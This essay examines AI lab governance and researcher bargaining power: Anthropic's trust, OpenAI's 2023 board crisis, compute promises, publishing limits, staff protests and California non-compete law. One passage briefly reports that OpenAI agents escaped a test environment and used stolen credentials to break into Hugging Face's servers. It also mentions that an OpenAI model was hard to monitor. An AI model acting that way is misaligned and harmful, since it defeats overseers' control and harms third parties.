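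Popular AI says the employees' votes cover "specified protections", which suggests that they concern changes to the control structure itself. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Both descriptions can be true if overruling or weakening the trust requires both the founders' votes and the employees' consent. Neither commentator states the majority required or lists every matter on which employees vote, so candidates who want to rely on Class E would need to check the filing's description of the share classes for both.

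Stockholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in some form from the start. A supermajority of them could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by lawyers who helped design it. The lawyers called this a failsafe against the trustees' actions. Giving employees a say in the override makes the trust harder to remove if many of them would refuse to weaken it.

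But employees also own a great deal of the company. By the outside estimate quoted earlier, up to 2,800 of them each hold more than $10 million in shares. If the trust's directors delayed a model and the share price fell by 10 per cent, each would lose more than $1 million on paper. An employee who joined for the mission may still support the delay, but one who joined for the shares could vote to help the founders end the delay. The strength of the protection Class E offers therefore depends on whom Anthropic hires.

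### OpenAI's original structure

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, but by 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give. It created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

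The board of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the company and had a duty to the mission, with no obligation to maximise investors' returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake. Employees had rights to a share of profits but no vote on directors. On paper, this was a stronger promise to employees than most companies make, because a board with little to gain from the company's growth could dismiss the chief executive without asking shareholders.

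### The crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) used that power to dismiss Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave staff no examples. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. By Monday the board had appointed its second interim chief executive, and Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new research group.

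Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026). Press reports at the time counted 738 signatures on a letter saying staff might join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Late on Tuesday the board gave way and Altman returned. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed him to stay on the board.

Loyalty to Altman is the simplest explanation for the signatures, since he had hired many of the signatories and led the company through its greatest success. But a signature didn't always mean that someone wanted him in charge. Sutskever, for example, signed three days after helping to dismiss him. Signing also required little commitment, because it wasn't a resignation, and each additional name made it safer for the next person to sign. Business Insider later reported that some staff had felt pressure to sign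 and that few really wanted to work for Microsoft.

Money is another explanation. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion, nearly three times its value earlier in the year, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Staff with vested equity could have lost millions of dollars.

But the sale can't directly explain all the signatures. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 had joined since then. Even if all 32 people who didn't sign were recent recruits, at least 363 of the 738 signatories, or 49 per cent, had worked there for less than a year. If the twelve-month vesting cliff that OpenAI later shortened already applied to them, they had nothing to sell. They still had unvested equity that would become worthless if the company collapsed, so money could have influenced them indirectly.

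The letter was mainly about the board. The signatories wrote that the directors had failed to provide evidence for their accusations and had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That could have been true under OpenAI's founding documents, but employees were unlikely to accept it from people who would not explain themselves. Distrust of the board would have affected both old and new staff, so it fits the breadth of the revolt better than the share sale does. Loyalty also gave people a reason to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show which motive mattered more.

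In 2024 WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI had hired to investigate Altman's dismissal, found that the directors had acted within their authority but that his conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. That spring, Toner said that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures.

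If Toner's account is right, the board was independent, had real power and was willing to use it, but lacked good information. The control structure, which existed partly to reassure employees, failed because they would not back it. OpenAI's models were of limited use without the people who could improve and run them, and a rich company had offered to hire those people.

### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

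In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its October 2025 restructuring abolished the profit caps and gave staff and investors ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. But the OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all the corporation's directors, regardless of the size of its stake.

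The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI accepted these terms, and in return the attorneys general did not oppose its restructuring.

Formally, OpenAI's foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust, since it chooses the corporation's whole board. But when the new structure began, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the corporation's board. Directors are unlikely to use the foundation's power to overrule a decision they have just approved at the corporation. OpenAI agreed to have a second director who serves only on the foundation's board within a year.

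The foundation also has far more money at stake. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026, its original 26 per cent holding would be worth $325 billion, or somewhat less after dilution. No director gets rich from this money, which is for charitable purposes, but the foundation plans to use it to cure diseases and so has a reason to want OpenAI's shares to rise.

The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its undertakings, a check that Anthropic's trust appears to lack. Anthropic's trust agreement can be enforced by the company itself and by large, long-standing stockholders, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which cites the trust's lawyers. But public officials can change their minds. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change its agreement with the attorneys general should the structure make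 it hard to list at a reasonable valuation.

OpenAI's employees have no formal role in any of this. They can vote whatever ordinary shares they own, but the foundation chooses the directors.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

After selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, its founders spent years seeking legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a structure similar to a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and a council of mostly senior Google executives remained responsible for reviewing the lab's work. Because Google owned DeepMind and paid for its research, the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

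Staff did not resign en masse after the talks failed. This is only weak evidence that they didn't care about independence, because they had never had it and many had unvested Alphabet shares. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still control just over half of its votes.

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). No separate body can overrule him on behalf of a mission. This has some appeal for recruits, because he can commit enormous sums to computing without persuading anyone. But a researcher who joins because of his plans has no protection if he changes them.

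xAI shows how little a promise is worth when it is cheap to reverse. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. By May 2024 it had given up that status without announcing it, and the change became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power with Musk, according to Ya Libnan.

Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. So the trust, rather than the founder share, distinguishes Anthropic's offer to recruits from Meta's or xAI's.

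### Evidence that governance moves people

Anthropic is the most obvious example. By the usual account, its co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 over a disagreement about how to develop AI safely. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 that it was wrong to attribute the split to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He described a disagreement about how to approach the work and said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. Amodei now leads a rival, so he has an interest in this version, but he and his colleagues did give up senior jobs to start a company with uncertain prospects.

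The split is better evidence that trust in leaders matters than that legal structures do. The group left OpenAI even though a non-profit controlled it and capped its investors' profits. Anthropic did not announce its governance trust until 2023, so its early employees joined without that protection.

Twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, writing that people at OpenAI had commonly cited the company's governance to candidates as a reason to choose it over Google or Anthropic. Some of the twelve had heard the same argument for staying when they were thinking of leaving. They were supporting one side in a court case, and at least one, Todor Markov, had since joined Anthropic. But they were describing conversations they had taken part in, and their account suggests that OpenAI thought its structure helped it recruit.

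Other people who left OpenAI wrote mostly about its priorities. Jan Leike said in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but he said a lack of support for such work was not his reason for leaving. He left Anthropic about six months later.

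Anthropic's structure hasn't prevented similar complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team there, wrote when he left in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including within the company.

These are statements by a few prominent people, and someone who leaves for a better-paid job has an obvious reason to give a principled explanation. But OpenAI grew from 770 employees at the time of the crisis to about 4,000 in 2025, even though its board had failed publicly and the company spent part of that period trying to end the non-profit's control. Meta also recruited heavily without offering any comparable protection. Governance probably affects a minority of candidates who care a lot about it, many of them in safety research, while most people give other things more weight.

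### The case against Anthropic's trust

That minority has reason to examine the trust closely. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could change the trust or its powers on terms the company had not disclosed. If the required majority were easy to assemble, trustees could act only when the largest investors agreed. A 2026 academic paper described by Fortune similarly criticized investors' power to terminate the trust, but still judged Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's.

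loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, looked for the override in the company charter that applied before the listing. The charter let Anthropic convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent as well as a large majority of several share classes. loops inferred that any way of overriding the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished on 7 October 2026. A promise can't reassure a candidate much if its exceptions are secret.

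The trust was also slow to use its power to appoint directors. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. For more than four months, the trust's appointees lacked a majority. They held three seats, directors chosen by shareholders held the other three, and the charter normally let Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie. The trustees may simply have been looking for a good candidate, but they could have filled the seat at any time.

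Mowshowitz has a different worry, that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees at the time of the listing were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was among the first trustees but left in 2024. The present trustees are well placed to notice if the company is badly run. They would find it harder to judge whether a model's test results justified a delay that its developers opposed, and might have to rely on those developers to explain the results.

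Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that stockholders in an ordinary corporation elect the directors and can remove them, and that directors often receive shares as pay, all of which pushes them towards financial returns. The company's answer is that trustees with no financial interest can choose directors who give more weight to the public purpose. The lawyers who helped to design the trust called it "a kind of modest experiment" and defended the failsafe as a protection against trustees who go wrong. That concern is reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors answer to almost nobody, and a trust that nobody could change might eventually do as much damage as one that was too easy to remove.

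Trustees also exert influence before any crisis, through the directors they choose. A director who asks awkward questions may change a decision without a public dispute, so the trust may have power even though there has been no well-known confrontation. It's unclear whether the trust could win one. If its directors dismissed Amodei, they would risk losing employees to rivals, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. OpenAI had 770 employees then, while Amodei's company has about 5,300, and several rivals are eager to hire them.

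## Computing power, research freedom and influence over company policy

Employees with good outside offers can ask for more than money, so an AI company has reason to maintain its staff's support even when there is no crisis. Axios reported that top researchers say they care deeply about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach.

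### Computing power as pay in kind

Computing power limits the experiments a researcher can run. Suppose one idea in ten improves a model, and testing an idea takes 500 chips for two weeks. A researcher who always has 500 chips can test 26 ideas a year and has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. With 100 chips, each test takes ten weeks, so the researcher can test only five ideas and the chance falls to 41 per cent. After a year, the researcher with more chips is much more likely to have a result that builds a reputation, even if the two are equally talented.

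Renting 500 H100 chips for a year would cost about $8.8 million at $2 an hour, roughly what some cloud companies charged per chip in 2025. Even a researcher paid that much couldn't easily buy the same thing, because they would be spending taxed income and wouldn't get the lab's data, code and models. For the lab, giving computing power is cheaper than giving cash, since it owns whatever the researcher discovers. The main drawback is that other teams can't use those chips for their own work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in October 2025 that dividing chips among teams was "pain and suffering".

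Candidates ask about chips before they join. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, said in early 2024 that he had tried to hire a senior researcher from Meta. The researcher told him to come back when he had 10,000 H100 chips, which would have cost about $300 million at around $30,000 each.

Meta used its chips as a selling point in its 2025 recruiting campaign. That July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's new division would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". He also told The Information that recruits used to ask how large a team they would run, but now wanted as few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible.

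A company can raise its computing power per researcher by buying chips or by employing fewer researchers. None of the labs publishes the figures needed to check Meta's claim, and a recruit would learn little from an average. A lab with 100,000 research chips and 500 researchers has an average of 200 chips per researcher. But if the main training run occupies 80,000 of the chips, only 40 per researcher are left for individual experiments.

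Smaller companies make different offers. Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use its training chips without approval. Ilya Sutskever argued in November 2025 that the gap in research computing power between Safe Superintelligence and its larger rivals was smaller than it looked, because the rivals use much of theirs to serve customers. Both were promoting their own companies, but Sutskever's argument gives candidates a good reason to ask how many chips a company has left for research after running its products.

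### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" over the next four years. The announcement also invited researchers to apply, so the promise was part of a job advertisement.

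The promise was less precise than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year when it made the promise, and its total then doubled every year, the team's share would depend heavily on how one read the wording.

| Year | OpenAI's total | Share if the team gets 20 units every year | Share if the team gets 20 units spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
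| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

OpenAI's promise amounted to less than a fifth of its computing power over the four years, and by most accounts the company did not keep it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20 per cent. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team.

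That summer Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing power to safety work across the whole company. He presented this as the previous year's promise, but it was a different one. Company-wide safety work can include testing products before release, which OpenAI would have had to do anyway.

The most visible consequence for OpenAI was the loss of staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AI had left. But the broken promise explains only some of the departures. Sutskever had an obvious reason to go because he had helped to dismiss Altman six months before his own departure. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, suggested that the company was creating divisions among its teams, according to Fortune (2024).

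Leike, a research leader at OpenAI, is the clearest case, because he complained about computing power and then left to do similar work for Anthropic, a direct competitor. The broken promise probably also made OpenAI's later promises less useful in recruiting. A candidate who expects to get only half of the promised chips needs a promise twice as large, or more money, to find the offer equally attractive.

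### Publishing and the choice of what to study

Stern's study found that biologists accepted about 25 per cent less pay from employers that let them publish, which suggests that researchers value this freedom highly. Publishing also lets every employer see what a researcher can do, which would otherwise be visible mainly to colleagues. A lab that allows publication therefore reveals its methods and helps rivals identify people worth hiring.

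The American labs used to accept both drawbacks, but they have become stricter about publishing as the commercial stakes have risen. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean told Google's researchers the company would hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. A month later OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic said the same year that it published safety research but generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

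The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules again, adding a six-month wait for "strategic" papers on generative AI and requiring researchers to convince more people before publishing. Google replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. The Information reported in October 2025 that researchers in Meta's older research group needed additional approval from the new superintelligence division to publish. Yann LeCun, who had argued in public that unpublished work is not science, reportedly considered resigning as chief scientist over this requirement. He left the next month, but his disagreements with Meta over Wang and language models were also reasons to go.

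Other departures are more clearly connected to publishing. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for very capable AI, left in October 2024. He wrote that the limits on what he could publish had become too much, though he also wanted to be independent of the industry he was writing about. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025. Wired reported that he told colleagues his team was drifting from rigorous research towards advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the approach internally, saying the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. Unnamed former Google DeepMind staff told the Financial Times that the lab's publishing rules had driven some people out, but gave no number.

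Someone who specialises in large training runs has less to gain by moving than Brundage and Cunningham, who studied the effects of AI on society, because none of the big American labs will let them publish how current models are trained. To publish that, they would have to go to a university, a new company or DeepSeek, which has published unusually detailed accounts of its methods. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek lost little by publishing and that its engineers took pride in seeing others build on their work. The company was then much less well known than its American rivals, so it had more to gain from attention.

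Researchers also leave so they can choose what to work on. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. The Financial Times reported soon afterwards that OpenAI's researchers had to apply for computing power and that projects outside its main language models often got too little or none. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power. Both accounts could be right if most of the long-term research was on language models.

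### How scarce staff gain influence

The same bargaining power can give researchers influence over what a company does outside the laboratory. In the earlier bidding example, Lab A would pay up to $130 million a year for a researcher it could hire for about $80 million, so losing that researcher would leave it $50 million a year worse off. Suppose a new policy would earn Lab A $80 million a year, but 20 such researchers dislike it enough that each becomes 10 percentage points more likely to leave. Lab A should expect to lose two of them, at a cost of $100 million a year, so it would do better to drop the policy. If it gained only $100,000 a year from each ordinary engineer after paying them, it would have to lose 1,000 of them to be $100 million a year worse off.

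The threat to leave depends on having somewhere better to go. If every frontier lab adopts the same policy, objectors can avoid it only by giving up frontier research. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints are more effective when the people making them could leave, but that when leaving is easy, those who would have complained most effectively may leave instead.

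Employees' influence over company policy can fade, as it has at Google. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees asked the company to end its military contracts, but Time reported three months later that they had received no meaningful response. Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025.

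### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Mission as Management*, an essay on Anthropic's culture by Meyer, a consultant, reports that the refusal cost the company a $200 million contract and led the department to label it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

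Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter urging their executives to back Anthropic's position. More than 30, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, filed a court brief in their personal capacities to support Anthropic. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned over the company's deal, and a senior OpenAI researcher moved to Anthropic.

None of this can explain Anthropic's refusal, which came first. Amodei had already written about the dangers of AI-powered surveillance, so he probably needed little persuading. Pressure from Anthropic's own staff may have mattered more later in the year. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers complicated the company's efforts to settle with the Pentagon, but does not say which terms they resisted.

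The evidence of influence is stronger at OpenAI. Within days, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Many customers were also switching to Claude, which alone could have made him act. The protest may have helped to change the contract's terms, but OpenAI kept the contract.

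In March a federal judge in California suspended the government's measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation. The brief from rivals' employees may have made Anthropic's case look less self-interested, but there is no public evidence that it decided either ruling.

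Meyer argues that a culture built on principle can attract and keep people in ways pay cannot. The dispute with the Pentagon surely helped Anthropic's reputation with some researchers. But Meyer names only one move to Anthropic after it, and the company's shares were rising fast enough to attract people who had no opinion about the dispute.

### Brockman's second donation

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who oppose what it regards as excessive regulation of AI. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the group had said that Brockman and his wife Anna would give it $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026, but only the first payment arrived.

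OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity, and in May he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports from internal messages that Kwon showed staff a draft of a blog post on the subject on 1 June. In the published version, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time".

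This is the strongest of the 2026 cases because the person who made the decision mentioned its effect on employees when he announced it to them. The decision also came before July, when OpenAI disclosed its most serious safety incident, so that incident cannot explain it. The cause is still somewhat uncertain. Leading the Future had told The New York Times in February that it expected the money by the end of March, so Brockman may have had second thoughts well before June. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside the company.

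The practical effect was small. Leading the Future had received $75 million, with $25 million from the Brockmans' first payment and $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. That was three-quarters of the $100 million it would have had with the Brockmans' second payment. It was still trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters report. In July, some OpenAI staff announced that they were putting together over $200,000 to support the Guardrails Alliance, according to Stan. That is roughly 1 per cent of the amount Brockman withheld, so his change of mind made a much bigger difference than their money could.

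Candidates who care about regulation can also compare the companies' political spending. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that would override state AI safety rules. That money came from the company, whereas OpenAI describes the Brockmans' gift as private.

### The petition to slow AI research

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About a week later, on 28 July, employees of several labs published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that no one could control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort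 to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow the whole field.

The petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. That is a large number for a field in which a few hundred people have the scarcest skills, but still a minority of staff. Even if every signatory had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about 22 per cent of its employees.

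OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition within hours, but this is weak evidence that it influenced them, because many company leaders already agreed with it. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis had proposed a US-led body with the power to slow the industry. Endorsing the petition also committed the companies to nothing until the government acted.

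Meta is a better test of employees' influence because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the petition. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, but Zuckerberg published a post the same day arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised control was itself more dangerous, according to 虎嗅网's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Zhao could evidently dissent in public, but Meta did not adopt his position.

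The government has not clearly adopted the petition's proposal either. In late September, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump, promising to work with independent auditors and to prevent their AI tools from entering other systems in unintended ways. The agreement addresses the Hugging Face incident more directly than it does the petition, since it provides no way to slow research.

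### OpenAI's changes of position on state laws

OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois in 2026 and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits of AI companies. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep the best researchers.

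OpenAI's spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate but ultimately bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. This is plausible, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company that summer. But OpenAI would also have reason to say this if it didn't want lawmakers to think that its employees set its policy.

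An earlier dispute helps distinguish the two explanations. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Former employees publicly criticised the company's opposition, and more than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill. OpenAI did not change its position, and the governor vetoed the bill. Researchers were already scarce in 2024, so staff pressure alone probably did not cause the change in 2026.

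By then, according to Curi's sources close to the companies, executives had also adapted to a political backlash against AI and had come to see some regulation as inevitable, so it made sense to help shape the rules. That makes supporting a state bill easier for a company than it was in 2024, and modest staff pressure may be enough to decide the matter. Employees probably influenced when and how OpenAI changed its position, but their own accounts are weak evidence that it would not have changed without them.

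People who wanted different policies from OpenAI also believe that its researchers have power. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" the company. The source had no reason to flatter them, but may have been looking for someone to blame for a disagreement with OpenAI's executives. A White House official told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner.

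### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there, warning that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Several other colleagues still at the company endorsed Coxon's concerns.

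Coxon left about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing. Under the usual terms, he would have kept his vested shares and lost the rest, which makes his warning more credible. His colleagues' replies suggest that Anthropic tolerates serious public criticism from senior staff, at least when many employees agree with it.

A company can tolerate criticism without acting on it. No change in Anthropic's safety practices has been publicly traced to Coxon's resignation, and Coxon can no longer argue for one from inside the company. Amodei promised on the day of the listing to pace training, but he already held that view before Coxon resigned, having signed the July petition.

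### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees

On 1 October 2026, the day after The New York Times revealed Brockman's reversal, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni, both researchers, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

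OpenAI told reporters that an investigation had confirmed that three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the specific violations.

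*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the account that the three gave in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the AI evaluation non-profit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

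They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about the difficulty of monitoring the model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

The two accounts partly overlap. Korbak could have broken a rule about what to share with METR while trying to help its audit, and Wang does not deny that she had access to the email account. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI would have dismissed employees who were not critics for the same conduct. The company had faced a similar accusation after dismissing two researchers for alleged leaks in April 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for comment, and that his warning to the board about weak security had annoyed the company. OpenAI disputed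 his account.

Two similar disputes are too few to establish a pattern, and a company that holds dangerous technology needs to control who sees what. But whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals can discourage other staff from speaking, because employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke will struggle to tell what is safe to say. Researchers who could quickly join another lab have less to fear than a programme manager or a foreign employee whose visa depends on the job.

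OpenAI could resolve some of the doubt by letting an independent reviewer examine the evidence without publishing it. The fear that OpenAI wanted to restrict outside scrutiny will also look less justified if METR keeps the access it had before October, but if OpenAI cuts that access without giving a separate reason, the letter's account will look much stronger.

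## The law on changing employers and on taking knowledge along

Threatening to leave gives an employee bargaining power only if they are free to join a rival. Many employers limit that freedom with non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a rival for a period. These clauses are void in California.

### California's ban

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which dates from 1872, voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court held that the section voids even narrow restrictions on employees. The main exception is for people who sell a business. A company that buys a start-up can stop the founders from competing with it for a while, but it can't do the same to engineers it hires in the ordinary way.

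Some employers kept putting void noncompete clauses in contracts, presumably because staff who didn't know the law would obey them. California passed two laws to stop this, both in force since January 2024. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful to include such a clause, and gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell affected staff that theirs was void. Under section 16600.5, employees can sue an employer that tries to enforce one, even if they signed it in another state. It is unclear how far courts in other states will accept this.

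The earlier bidding example shows how the ban on non-competes can raise pay. Lab B would pay up to $80 million for a year of a researcher's work. Suppose the researcher now works at Lab A, and the value of what they know halves each year. Lab B would pay up to $120 million for two years, $80 million for the first and $40 million for the second. With a one-year non-compete, the researcher couldn't join Lab B until the second year, so Lab B would offer at most $40 million. Lab A could then keep the researcher for both years for little more than $40 million, instead of $120 million.

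Few people demand extra pay for signing a non-compete, though researchers could in principle do so. *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021), a survey of American workers, found that only about 10 per cent of those who signed one had negotiated over it. About a third first saw the clause after accepting the job.

Employers defend non-competes as a way to protect what they spend on training, and there is some evidence for this. Evan Starr's *Consider This* (2019) found that workers received 14 per cent more training in states with average enforcement than in states with none, though they earned about 4 per cent less. At a frontier lab, training might mean letting a junior researcher lead an expensive run. A Californian lab can't stop that researcher from taking the experience to a rival, which helps explain why it relies so heavily on unvested shares.

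### Comparisons between places and periods

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Those in California's other computer clusters moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that state law plays a part. But outside the computer industry, Californians moved no more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

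Changes in the law give better evidence than comparisons between states that differ in many ways. In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, while reforming its competition law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors' job changes. The rate at which Michigan inventors changed employers fell by about 8 per cent relative to inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes, and by roughly twice as much among those in narrow technical fields. People who lead large training runs probably resemble those specialists more than they resemble the average inventor.

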